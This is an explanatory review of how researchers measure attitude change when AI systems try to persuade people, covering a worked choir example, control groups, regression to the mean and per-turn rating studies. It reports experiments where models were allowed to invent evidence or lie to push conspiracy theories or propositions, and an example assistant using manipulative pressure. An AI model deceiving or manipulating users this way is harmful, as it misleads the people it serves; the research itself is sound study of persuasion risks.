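# How users' attitudes change during persuasive conversations with AI systems

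## What changes in a persuasive conversation, and what can be observed

In a persuasive conversation with an AI system, a chatbot or voice assistant tries to persuade a person to accept a claim, choose a product or take an action. Most of the systems that researchers now study are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to write replies. Researchers have had these models argue with people about conspiracy theories, party politics and charitable giving. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* that most of these studies ask for each person's opinion before and after the conversation. A different answer may not mean that the person has changed their mind or will act differently, and a single experiment can find evidence of one without the other.

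Suppose a town library has instructed its chat assistant to fill places in a community choir. When Nora asks about opening hours, the assistant asks whether she has heard about the choir that meets on Thursdays. She replies that singing isn't really her thing. The assistant writes that there are no auditions and that nobody sings alone, and Nora says that's good to know, because singing alone was what put her off. The assistant mentions that members often describe rehearsal as the best evening of their week. Nora says her Thursdays are already quite full. The assistant writes that most people who hesitate are glad afterwards that they came, and that places are going fast. Nora answers, "Maybe you're right. I'll have a think."

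The assistant here is the persuader and Nora is the persuadee. The persuasion target, which is what the persuader wants her to accept, is joining the choir. A turn is one message from each side, so the conversation has four turns, although some studies count every message as a turn. If someone had asked Nora in each turn how much she favoured joining, her four answers, in order, would form a trajectory. Her first answer would serve as her starting point because the assistant offers no argument until the second turn.

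### Attitude, belief, desire, intention and behaviour

Several things about Nora could change over those four turns, and psychologists distinguish between them. Her attitude is her evaluation of the target as good or bad. Tormala and Rucker (2025), in the field survey *Attitudes*, define an attitude as a person's general evaluation of some entity, which may draw on thoughts, feelings, memories and past behaviour. Albarracin, Zanna and colleagues (2021), in a handbook introduction also titled *Attitudes*, start from an older definition by Eagly and Chaiken, for whom the core of an attitude is "evaluating a particular entity with some degree of favor or disfavor".

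The same handbook defines a belief as the perceived likelihood that an object has a certain attribute. Nora at first believed that choir members have to sing alone. She could check that by asking the choirmaster, and anybody else who asked would get the same answer. There is no similar way to check whether the choir is a good use of a Thursday.

The expectancy-value model, which Tormala and Rucker trace to Fishbein's work in the 1960s, gives a formula for how beliefs can shape attitudes. The probability that a person gives to each attribute is multiplied by how good or bad they would find it, and the attitude is the sum of these products. Suppose Nora puts a probability of 0.7 on having to sing alone, which she would rate at −3, and 0.4 on making friends, which she would rate at +3. The sum is (0.7 × −3) + (0.4 × 3) = −0.9. The assistant's second message cuts the first probability to 0.1,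 which raises the sum to +0.9. Her attitude has changed from unfavourable to favourable, although she still rates both outcomes the same.

Attitudes can also change without a change in belief. Tormala and Rucker contrast the belief-based models with Zajonc's finding that people come to like even a nonsense word more after repeated exposure to it. A higher rating after a ten-minute conversation about a choir is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that any particular argument convinced the person.

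Desire and intention are closer to action. *PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models infer people's mental states in persuasive dialogues. It treats desire as a state that motivates behaviour without a firm commitment, and intention as a deliberate commitment to pursue a goal. Nora may think well of the choir, and even want to go, but not yet intend to. Her behaviour is whether she actually goes on Thursday evening.

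None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. Tormala and Rucker recount a 1934 study in which LaPiere compared what American hotel and restaurant owners said about serving a young Chinese couple with what they did when such a couple arrived. Their stated attitudes were much more negative than their conduct. Studies like this find a gap partly because they measure an attitude towards one thing and behaviour towards another. A person can love Yosemite National Park and dislike the drive, so an attitude towards the park predicts a visit less well than an attitude towards visiting. It therefore makes more sense to ask Nora about joining this choir on Thursdays than about choral music, which someone who will never turn up could still praise.

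What people do also depends on other people's approval and on practical control, and even people with a settled intention don't always act on it. Webb and Sheeran pooled experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* reports that medium-to-large changes in intention in these experiments produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour, about 0.36 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people differ).

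An attitude measured in the middle of a conversation may also be short-lived. Albarracin and colleagues allow for attitudes that people store in memory and retrieve, and for attitudes that people work out on the spot from whatever information is prominent at that moment. A rating that Nora gives seconds after reading about the best evening of the week may be of the second kind. She would be sincerely reporting a real evaluation, but she might no longer hold it by Thursday.

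Research on AI persuasion uses "belief", "attitude" and "intention" inconsistently, so two papers that both report a shift in beliefs may have measured different things. Moore and colleagues use "belief" to mean a person's agreement with any proposition in their experiment. One proposition is that social media are making people stupid, which is roughly a belief in the handbook sense. Another, drawn from a participant's own situation, is "I should leave my current job for a less stressful role". Agreement with that is closer to an attitude towards an action, or even an intention. In the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, a "belief" question asks what one speaker thinks the other's attitude is, such as Bob's belief that Alice is hesitant about a garden tour.

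### The belief-desire-intention model

The belief-desire-intention model, which comes from philosophy, puts these states in an order. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman argued against the view that intending something is merely having the right desires and beliefs. He saw people as planners who often settle in advance what they will do. Bratman (1987) developed this idea into a theory in which intentions are elements of partial plans that shape further reasoning. If Nora has decided to go to choir on Thursday, she stops considering other ways to spend the evening and starts thinking about which bus to take.

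Builders of persuasive systems use a simplified, sequential version. In Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, beliefs lead to desires, desires to intentions, and intentions to actions. For example, Nora learns that nobody sings alone, starts wanting to go, decides to go on Thursday, and goes.

An observer stands at the other end of this chain. The persuader, or a researcher with the chat log, has only Nora's words and must reason backwards from them. Ma and colleagues write the procedure as three functions. With *h* for the dialogue so far, up to turn *t*, the system estimates:

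- the intention from the history, *i*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ);
- the desire from that intention, *d*ₜ = *f*(*i*ₜ);
- the belief from both, *b*ₜ = *f*(*i*ₜ, *d*ₜ).

Each *f* stands for a different inference. The system then chooses its next persuasive strategy based on the three estimates. It counts as successful if the desire it infers at the next turn has shifted towards the target.

Inferring intention first, then desire, then belief makes the procedure easy to inspect, but an early mistake affects every later step. The system infers desire from the estimated intention alone, so if it misreads "I'll have a think" as a plan to attend, it will also infer a wish to attend, and then some belief that would explain the wish. The words are also ambiguous in a way that better reading could not resolve. Nora might write them because she is convinced but busy, unconvinced but polite, or keen to sing but doubtful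 that the choir is as friendly as the assistant claims. Bratman's point about planning further weakens the link between intention and desire, since a person can firmly intend to go because she promised a neighbour, with hardly any desire for the choir itself.

### Three sources of readings

To measure these changes, researchers can ask the user for a rating, infer a label from the user's words, or observe what the user does later.

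A rating is a person's own report of their attitude. Moore and colleagues ask "How much do you agree with the proposition shown?" and take an answer from 0 to 100. This method assumes that people know their attitudes and can report them, an assumption Tormala and Rucker date to Thurstone in 1928. Some psychologists doubt that this is true of attitudes that come to mind automatically, and people may also know what they think but prefer not to say. Still, a user can give the rating to the researcher without showing it to the persuader, which removes one reason to answer politely.

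Inferring a label does not require interrupting the conversation. A human annotator or another language model reads Nora's messages and assigns each a value, such as −1, 0 or 1 for an unwilling, hesitant or willing user. The label measures stated desire, the willingness that her words express. But Nora addresses those words to the persuader, and she also uses them for other purposes, such as ending the conversation without giving offence.

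Actions are harder to fake, and they are usually what a charity or campaign wants. But they are a rough measure of attitudes. Whether Nora attends doesn't show how much her opinion of the choir has moved, and a cancelled bus could keep her away even if she were enthusiastic.

The three measures can disagree at the end of a conversation. Nora ends hers by writing "Maybe you're right." One annotator might read this as agreement and label her willing, while a more cautious one might label her hesitant. Asked privately, she rates joining the choir 45 out of 100, slightly on the unfavourable side of the midpoint. On Thursday she stays home instead of going. Someone with only the transcript could report a success, and someone with only the attendance list could report a failure, while her ratings might show a real but modest improvement from where she began. She might also stay at 45 but go because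 a friend asks her.

People may agree to something in a conversation and then not do it. *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) paired up online workers, all human, and asked one of each pair to persuade the other to give part of the task payment to the charity Save the Children. Afterward, each person privately entered a donation in a text box. Of the 236 persuadees who had agreed during the conversation to donate, 88 gave nothing, 22 gave less than they had said, and 7 gave more. They made the decision within minutes of agreeing, so forgetting is unlikely to explain why 88 gave nothing. Politeness towards a partner who was still present seems a likelier cause, though we can't confirm this from the counts.

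Persuasion by AI can also affect people's ratings and actions differently. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had language models urge British adults to sign real petitions, while a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and an email address. In the second of two experiments, the persuasive conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petition by 0.15 of a standard deviation. But the versions of the persuader that raised support most were not the ones that raised signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second.

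With so few points to correlate, and with the eight strategies differing little in their effect on signing, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The correlations also compare versions of the persuader, not individual people. The result is more convincing because the gains in attitude came mostly from people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the gains in signing came mostly from people who had. Supporters may have signed without any change in attitude. However, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI's advantage over human persuaders on attitudes appeared again when the outcome was real money for charity. Attitude ratings may therefore rank persuaders correctly by their effect on behavior in one setting but not in another, and checking this requires a study that measures both.

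### Equal endpoints, different paths

Even a researcher who trusts ratings completely has to decide how often to ask for them. The two invented series below give Nora's rating at each turn.

| Path | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Last minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early jump | 30 | 60 | 50 | 45 | +15 |
| Steady climb | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | +15 |

A study that measures attitudes only at the start and the end will record the same 15-point gain for both paths. The changes in between are +30, −10 and −5 on the first path and +5 each time on the second. On the second path, every message seems to have helped a little, and a longer conversation might have helped more. On the first, Nora's whole gain came with the news that nobody sings alone, and she lost half of it as she heard the praise from members and the warning about places going fast. Someone who had only the endpoints might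 credit the gain to the assistant's persistence, even though persistence may have reduced it.

The size of the effect also depends on when the conversation ends. If the assistant had stopped after the second turn, the same before-and-after comparison would have given +30 on one path and +5 on the other.

The peak of a person's attitude during a conversation may matter as much for their behaviour as where it ends. Tormala and Rucker describe a study of voters in congressional elections in which attitude and vote were most steeply linked around the neutral point. A shift from slightly against a candidate to slightly in favour went with a larger difference in voting than an equal shift among people already in favour. If Nora's choices work in the same way, a sign-up form in the second turn, when her rating was 60, might have reached her while she was in favour. By the fourth turn her rating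 is back below the neutral point, and on the steady climb it never crosses that point.

Some real people show a similar early jump. Moore and colleagues asked participants for a rating after each message from an AI persuader and sorted 84 of the trajectories into two groups. The 44 people in one group barely moved, while the other 40, on average, shifted a good deal early on and then drifted part of the way back. An average of first and last ratings over all 84 would describe neither group well. A trajectory can help narrow down what caused a jump, but it cannot prove that the message just before it was the cause. Nora, for example, may have been mulling over something she read two turns earlier.

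## Comparing attitudes before and after the conversation

Nora's rating rose by 15 points between her first turn and her last. To know whether the assistant caused the rise, a researcher would need to know what her rating would have been without its arguments, which nobody can observe. Researchers therefore compare a group of people whom an AI tried to persuade with a similar group who did not see its arguments.

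### The standard design

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this method in three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. All three followed the same steps:

1. Each participant rates a set of statements about one issue from 0 to 100.
2. A random draw sends the participant either to a persuasive model or to a control group.
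3. The model argues for a position that the researchers fixed in advance. The conversation lasts between two and ten turns, and in practice averaged seven turns and nine minutes.
4. The participant rates the same statements again.
5. The researchers compare the average second ratings of the two groups, adjusting for the first ratings.

Because the study randomly chooses who talks to the persuasive AI, the groups should otherwise differ only by chance, including in how much their opinions would have changed anyway. If the groups' second ratings differ by more than chance could explain, the conversation probably changed people's answers.

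The timing of the first rating can matter too. In the best-known experiments on conspiracy beliefs, participants explained why they believed a theory and then rated a written summary of it. Explaining the belief might have weakened or strengthened it before the first rating. The summary often included the participant's own evidence, so a lower rating later might only mean that the person had given up one bad argument. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had one group rate the belief before giving their evidence and another group rate a summary without it. Belief still fell in both groups.

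Some persuaders argue for a claim with one person and against it with the next, so researchers need a common scale for success. Signed change provides one:

signed change = (after − before) × *s*

Here *s* is 1 if the persuader argues for the target and −1 if it argues against it. Suppose the library's assistant argues for the choir when talking to Nora and Priya, and against it when talking to Omar.

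| Person | Assistant argues | Before | After | *s* | Signed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | for | 30 | 45 | 1 | +15 |
| Omar | against | 70 | 62 | −1 | +8 |
| Priya | for | 40 | 35 | 1 | −5 |

Omar's rating fell in the direction the assistant argued for, so he counts as a success. Priya's rating moved in the opposite direction to the assistant's argument. The average signed change is +6. To estimate the persuasive effect, the researcher also gives each person in the control group an *s*, based on the side the assistant would have taken with them. If the control group's average signed change is +2, the estimated effect is 6 − 2 = 4 points.

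### Points, percentages and standard deviations

Researchers usually call one point on a 0–100 scale a percentage point, which is easy to mistake for a percentage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's persuasive effect was 10.60 points when they told it to rely on facts and evidence, compared with 8.34 points with a basic instruction. That is a gain of about 2 points, or 27%. When the outcome is a yes or a no, such as signing a petition, a gain of one percentage point means one extra person in every hundred. On an attitude scale, an average gain of one point might come from a hundred people who each moved by one point.

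The other common unit is the standard deviation, which allows comparisons between scales of different lengths. The size of an effect in this unit depends heavily on who took part. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and kept only those who rated it between 25 and 75. In their first experiment, an AI that argued against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, which was 22% of the starting level and 1.06 standard deviations. An effect above 0.8 is conventionally considered large, but these figures imply a standard deviation of only about 11 points, because the screening had removed everyone with a strong opinion. In a group with a standard deviation of 28, the same 12.1-point drop would be 0.43 standard deviations.

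Some researchers divide the average change by the standard deviation of the changes rather than of the ratings. This makes the effect look larger if the two sets of ratings are equally spread and correlate above 0.5. Reporting the change in points is therefore safer for comparing studies that use the same 0–100 scale, even though it doesn't show how much people's initial ratings varied.

### Chance error that looks like persuasion

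A persuader that always argues against a person's first answer can appear to succeed without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 100 library users all have a true attitude of 50 towards the choir, but each answer is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 too low. The first time, 50 people answer 60 and 50 answer 40. The assistant argues against the choir with the first group and for it with the second, and its arguments have no effect.

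People make new random errors the second time they answer. Of the 50 people who first answered 60, about 25 answer 60 again and 25 answer 40, so their average drops to 50. The other group's average rises from 40 to 50 for the same reason. If *s* is −1 for the first group and 1 for the second, both groups have a signed change of +10.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Extreme first answers contain, on average, more error in the extreme direction, and that error doesn't recur in the second answer. If the assistant had argued for the choir with everybody, the fall among one half of the users would have cancelled the rise among the other half. Choosing its side by a coin toss would also have removed the bias, on average. Here the first answer determined *s*, so regression to the mean was counted as persuasion. A control group solves the problem because it would also show a signed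 change of +10, and subtracting that from the +10 in the conversation group gives an estimated effect of 0.

Selecting participants by their first answer causes the same problem even when the persuader always argues one way. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues analysed only people who had rated their belief in a conspiracy theory at 50 or above before an AI argued against it. Some of them had presumably overstated their belief and would have given a lower rating the second time anyway. The paper's second study therefore had 203 people talk with the AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or the merits of cats and dogs instead.

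The size of the error depends on how consistently people answer. If the two ratings have the same average *m* and the same spread, and correlate at *r*, people whose first answer was *x* will average *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*) the second time. In the choir example, *r* is 0 because everyone has the same true attitude. In the control group of *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment on spoken conversations, *r* was 0.94. At that value, people who first answer 80 in a group averaging 50 will average 78.2 the second time.

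Regression to the mean may not show up until after a single session, because people can remember where they put a slider a few minutes ago and repeat that answer, including any error in it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) offers some evidence of this. Control participants who began above 5 on its rating scale showed no significant change over five minutes, but their ratings had fallen by a follow-up more than two weeks later. A study that measures whether attitude changes last therefore needs to include its control group in both the first and the later survey.

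A control group doesn't have to chat with an AI to reveal drift in attitudes. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), control participants watched a nonpolitical video or browsed a blank page. They answered the same questions as everyone else, so any drift would show in their answers. However, they did not talk with a chatbot. Participants in an active control group do, in a similar conversation on a neutral topic.

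An active control, in which participants chat with the AI about an unrelated topic, matters most when the attitude being measured concerns AI. Six of the twelve topics in *DeliberationBench* (2026) concerned how chatbots and people interact, and a pleasant chat about anything might change someone's view of those, so its control participants talked to the chatbot about travel. Even with an active control, people who have just spent nine minutes hearing one side of an argument can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for, while people who chatted about travel have no reason to guess.

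### Earlier persuasive systems

Researchers measured attitudes before and after persuasive dialogues long before large language models existed. In *Persuading Users through Counseling Dialogue with a Conversational Agent* (2009), Schulman and Bickmore tested a computer counsellor that argued for regular exercise. Their 47 participants ranked ten statements about exercise by importance, went through about 30 turns of scripted dialogue, and ranked the statements again. Participants did the rankings on a separate computer so that they wouldn't feel that the counsellor was asking the questions.

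On average, the statements moved about 0.3 of a rank in the intended direction. Every participant went through the persuasive dialogue, so it's impossible to tell how much of this change came from simply thinking about exercise twice. One participant said that the conversation had prompted more thought, but added, "I don't think anything was that different." The comparisons between versions of the counsellor are more reliable because the researchers assigned participants to them at random. The change was smaller among people who first made small talk with the counsellor than among those who didn't. With an animated counsellor, the average change was 0.83 of a rank without small talk and −0.03 with it, though these groups had only 9 and 13 members.

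*Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021) describes a chatbot that chose its arguments to suit each user in a debate about whether British universities should stop charging fees of £9,000 a year. It used a map of which arguments counter which others. It predicted which concerns mattered most to each user, such as education or student well-being, from a short personality test and some personal details. It also estimated which arguments the user already believed. Before each reply, it simulated many possible continuations of the debate and picked the argument with the best expected result. Users replied by choosing counterarguments from a menu.

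Hadoux and colleagues' chatbot always argued against the user's first answer. The opinion slider ran from −3 to 3 and didn't accept 0, so even users with no opinion had to pick a side, which the chatbot then opposed. Regression to the mean could therefore have inflated the chatbot's success, since such answers may drift back toward the middle without any persuasion. The researchers partly addressed this with a second version that also opposed the first answer but picked its counterarguments at random instead of tailoring them to the user. Any inflation should affect both versions about equally, so the difference between them shows how much the tailoring added.

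That difference was modest. About 56% of the people who debated the tailoring version moved in its direction, and the average changes for the two versions were close. Hadoux and colleagues favour the tailoring version because it produced a statistically significant change and the random version did not. But two results that are nearly the same can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold, so this is weak evidence that tailoring helped.

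### Asking people whether they changed their minds

It would be simpler to skip the first rating and ask Nora afterwards whether the assistant had made her more or less keen on the choir. Pollsters often ask questions like this. In 2017, when a polling firm asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, the Republican Senate candidate, made them more or less likely to support him, 29% said more likely.

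Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, doubt that the allegations made many of these voters like Moore better. The voters more likely meant that they supported him anyway. They were asked how their attitude had changed, but they answered by saying how they felt about him. This is called response substitution, and it usually makes an event look more influential than it was.

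To test the idea, Graham and Coppock told people that a colleague had accused Tony Cornish, a little-known Republican state legislator, of sexual harassment. When asked how the accusation affected their support for Cornish, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, and 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. The researchers also ran an experiment in which only some people read about the accusation and everyone then rated their support on a seven-point scale. Contrary to what people had said when asked directly, the accusation lowered support for Cornish by 2.01 points among Republicans and had no measurable effect among Democrats, who supported him little to begin with.

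People reported less change if they could first state their level of support. Over nine such tests, this cut the share who reported any change by 10 percentage points.

Graham and Coppock propose a counterfactual format instead. Respondents first report their present attitude, *Y*(1), and then guess what they would have answered if they hadn't known the information, *Ỹ*(0). The estimated effect is *Y*(1) − *Ỹ*(0), while the true effect is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0), so the method's accuracy depends on how well people guess. In the Cornish case, the estimates were −1.07 for Republicans and −0.49 for Democrats. These are still wrong, but they correctly show a larger effect among Republicans.

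Across 20 comparisons with experimental results, the direct question got the direction of the effect wrong 12 times and the counterfactual format 3 times. Graham and Coppock originally wrote that none of those three mistakes involved an effect distinguishable from zero. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* corrects this, stating that one of them did, the Cornish estimate for Democrats.

Asking people to rate their attitude before and after a conversation avoids response substitution, since neither question mentions change. The counterfactual format is more useful when there is no first rating, for instance with people who have already talked to a chatbot at home. Researchers could ask them how they would have answered without that conversation. Their replies would show how they believe the chatbot affected their opinion, which may differ from its actual effect.

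### A conversation against a single message

To test whether conversation itself adds anything, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking to the model. Conversation moved attitudes 2.94 points more than the message when GPT-4o wrote both (41% more), and 3.60 points more with GPT-4.5 (52% more). These figures imply that the message moved attitudes by about 7 points and conversation by about 10.

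With samples this large, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Its cause is harder to establish because a conversation differs from a short message in at least two ways: the model can respond to what the person writes, and it writes much more. In the conspiracy theory experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, versions of GPT-4o wrote between about 820 and 1,250 words per conversation, four to six times the length of the short message.

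Conversations may persuade more than the 200-word messages partly because their extra text has room for more facts. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in each political conversation and found that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, so even if the 200-word messages had contained none, the extra claims would account for only about 1.7 points (5.6 × 0.30), well short of either gap. This gives some support to a separate benefit from interaction, but the 0.30 figure comes from comparing eight persuasion strategies that also differed in other ways, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may have made more claims than the average model.

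In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues told the AI in one condition to keep its replies as short as possible. This roughly halved their length, but belief in the conspiracy theory still fell substantially. The effect also held in another condition, where 364 people received a single message instead of a dialogue. Only an instruction to persuade without facts or arguments weakened the effect much.

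The two findings may be compatible. The single message in *Just the Facts* answered reasons the person had just written down, so it already did much of what the early turns of a conversation do. This explanation could still hold even though Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving the model information about the person never added more than 1 point, because they measured that effect within conversations, where people can state their reasons anyway. A stricter test would give each reader the complete transcript of somebody else's conversation, which would keep the amount of text the same but remove the chance to reply.

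*Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025) compared live conversations with static text and found almost no difference. The study asked 200 people five yes-or-no questions about Israeli public policy, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. Fifty people discussed the questions with a GPT-4 chatbot on the messaging service Telegram, and another 50 read a paragraph by the chatbot on each question. The remaining 100 were split the same way, with humans in place of the chatbot. People changed 48 of 250 answers (19.2%) after talking to the chatbot and 46 of 250 (18.4%) after reading its paragraphs.

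The proportion of changed answers is much weaker evidence of persuasion than it looks. A yes-or-no answer misses anyone who became less sure without switching sides, and a difference of 3 points on a 0–100 scale might change very few answers. The count also includes switches both towards and away from the partner's view, and the study had no control group. Havin and Kleinman treat the proportion as significant because its confidence interval excludes zero, but a proportion can't be negative, and people who answer the same question twice will sometimes switch for no reason. However, they report that people changed their answers more often when they had disagreed with their partner at the start, especially in live conversation, which suggests that persuasion accounts for some of the switching.

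*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons of AI with human persuaders, five from conversations and seven from single messages. AI's lead over humans did not differ significantly between the two formats. That lead could be the same even if conversation were far more persuasive for both, so the result doesn't settle whether conversation changes attitudes more. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues remain the best evidence that conversation persuades more than a fixed short message.

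### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracy theories

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI argued for one side of each issue. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used the same method to test whether an AI can lead people towards false beliefs as easily as away from them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory and, except where noted in the table, allowed it to invent evidence. The figures are average changes in points, and a positive number means movement towards the model's assigned side.

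| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | +13.6 | +12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | +12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | +11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +18.5 |

Costello and colleagues didn't include a control group because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change among people who chatted about something else. They hardly needed one to measure the overall strength of persuasion. If belief would have drifted upwards by *d* points without the persuasion, the drift adds *d* to the first column and subtracts *d* from the second, so their average stays the same. For GPT-4o without safeguards, that average is about 12.9 points.

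However, drift can bias the comparison between the columns, because a drift of *d* shifts the gap between them by 2*d*. With the first two models, the researchers found no significant difference between promoting a theory and refuting it. That conclusion depends on the drift being close to zero here too, which the earlier studies make likely.

Similar averages also hid differences in how individuals changed. Without safeguards, GPT-4o shifted 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, but 7% when it argued for one. Many people came to think that a theory might have some truth to it, while a smaller number almost entirely stopped believing one.

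The instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of promoting a theory by roughly two-thirds and left refutation about as strong as before. The effect shrank partly because the model didn't promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The model was also less persuasive when it did argue for the theory, with 64% of the effect it had without the instruction. The remaining effect came largely from true statements that the model selected or arranged to mislead. GPT-5.2, which received no such instruction, mostly argued against the theories it was supposed to promote and lowered belief by 14.0 points.

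After the second rating, every participant whose model had been told to promote a theory learned that the model might have used false information. A second AI then went through the conversation and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after the conversation, then fell to 10 after the correction. Corrections clearly work in the short term, but the size of the drop is less certain because people who have just learned that an experiment deceived them know which answer is expected.

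Costello and colleagues argue that a wish to please the researchers can't explain their main results. In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the models argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini and Grok argued for one, that share rose by less than 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant, even though private belief rose by 16 to 23 points. A general wish to please should have affected the posts as much as the ratings. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because people can easily change a private rating but may hesitate to put their name to a conspiracy theory, even in a post that nobody will see.

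## Asking for a rating after every message

None of these before-and-after experiments could have distinguished Nora's early jump from her steady climb, because that requires ratings during the conversation. Moore and colleagues collected such ratings with PersuasionTrace, a web platform they built for persuasion experiments. The platform also includes a simulated user.

The platform asks for the same 0–100 agreement rating before the conversation, after every message from the persuader, and once more at the end. With *t* messages from the persuader, the trajectory is:

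*b*ₚᵣₑ, *b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₜ, *b*ₚₒₛₜ

A four-turn conversation therefore yields six ratings instead of two. Between *b*₁ and *b*₂, the participant writes a reply and then reads the persuader's second message. If writing the reply makes Nora more favorable to the choir, that change will appear to come from the second message. The persuader sends no message between *b*ₜ and *b*ₚₒₛₜ, so the difference between those ratings gives a rough estimate of how much people's answers vary without a new argument.

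### The people and the persuader

Between January and May 2026, Moore and colleagues recruited English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a site where people take part in research for pay. They excluded anyone whose messages averaged fewer than ten characters or who took less than five seconds on average to reply. That left 255 people, who each had one conversation.

The persuader, OpenAI's GPT-5, argued for the proposition if the person's first rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise, so regression to the mean could have affected the results. It was told to build rapport, allowed to lie, and limited to 300 characters per message, so four messages came to about 200 words at most. That is roughly the length of the single static message in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and a small fraction of what GPT-4o wrote in the conspiracy experiments. The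 trajectories show how people respond to short, chatty arguments, and may not apply to long replies full of facts.

| Group | People | What they discussed | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 9 | A neutral topic, such as dogs against cats | Text, four turns |
| Standard | 32 | A general proposition, such as whether students should wear uniforms | Text, four turns |
| Personal | 106 | A real decision in the participant's own life | Text, two to ten turns |
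| Audio | 24 | A general proposition | Speech with a transcript, four turns |
| Related beliefs | 84 | Whether social media are making people stupid | Text, four turns, with extra questions before and after |

The control group rated one proposition while talking about something else. The standard, personal and audio groups each had a larger average signed change than the control group (p ≤ 0.002 after correcting for three comparisons).

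The control group had only nine people. That was enough to detect a difference partly because their ratings hardly moved. The published test statistics imply that changes in the control group varied only about a third as much as changes in the personal group. But nine people are too few to estimate precisely how far ratings drift without persuasion. If the standard deviation of the changes was 25 points in the personal group and 8 in the control group, the margin of error on the control group's average change would be about 6 points either way. All three comparisons also use the same nine people, so one unusual person would affect every result.

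The groups may also have differed in other ways, because Moore and colleagues filled them by quota, partly at different times, and they advise caution in comparing them. The experiment is useful for the ratings collected during the conversations, but it adds little to what much larger studies have found about how far conversations change people's attitudes.

### Two kinds of trajectory

Moore and colleagues looked for patterns over time in the related-beliefs group, whose 84 members all discussed the same claim about social media. At least 54 of them began with a rating of 65 or more, so the persuader mostly argued against the claim. The analysis had four steps:

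1. Turn each person's ratings into a normalised record of cumulative movement since the first rating.
2. Drop the starting point, which is the same for everybody, and add the number of turns.
3. Rescale every measure to the same average and spread, so that no single turn dominates.
4. Sort the people into two clusters with a method called k-means. It places two centres among the trajectories, assigns each person to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats until the clusters settle.

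The 44 people in the first cluster barely moved, with an average final change of 0.039 towards the persuader's side. The 40 people in the second cluster jumped early and then moved partly back, with an average final change of 0.437.

Moore and colleagues don't give a unit for these two figures, but elsewhere in the paper they write beliefs as fractions. For example, a simulated user who goes from 0.01 to 0.93 has moved by 0.92. If these figures are also fractions, the averages are 3.9 and 43.7 points on the 0–100 scale. The figures are very unlikely to be in points already, because a change of less than half a point would not be called substantial.

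Across all 84 people, the average change would then be about 23 points, more than twice the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found for political issues. The two numbers aren't equivalent, because no control group's change was subtracted from the 23 points, which also include any regression to the mean among the many people who began near the top of the scale. People may also change their minds about social media more easily than about politics.

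Finding two clusters is weak evidence that there are two kinds of people, because k-means produces as many clusters as the researcher requests, whether or not the data contain any natural division. If people's final changes were spread evenly from −16 to +64 points, cutting that range in half would give one group averaging 4 points and another averaging 44, almost exactly the published result. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall, and that distinguishing subtler differences in the shape of their paths will take more data.

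The evidence for two types of participants would be better if a histogram of their final attitude changes had a clear dip in the middle, or if two typical paths predicted new participants' ratings better than a single path scaled up or down.

Sorting people by how far they moved would not by itself explain why the second cluster moved early and then slipped back. But this path is an average of 40 people, so some may have climbed steadily while others jumped and fell back further than the average shows.

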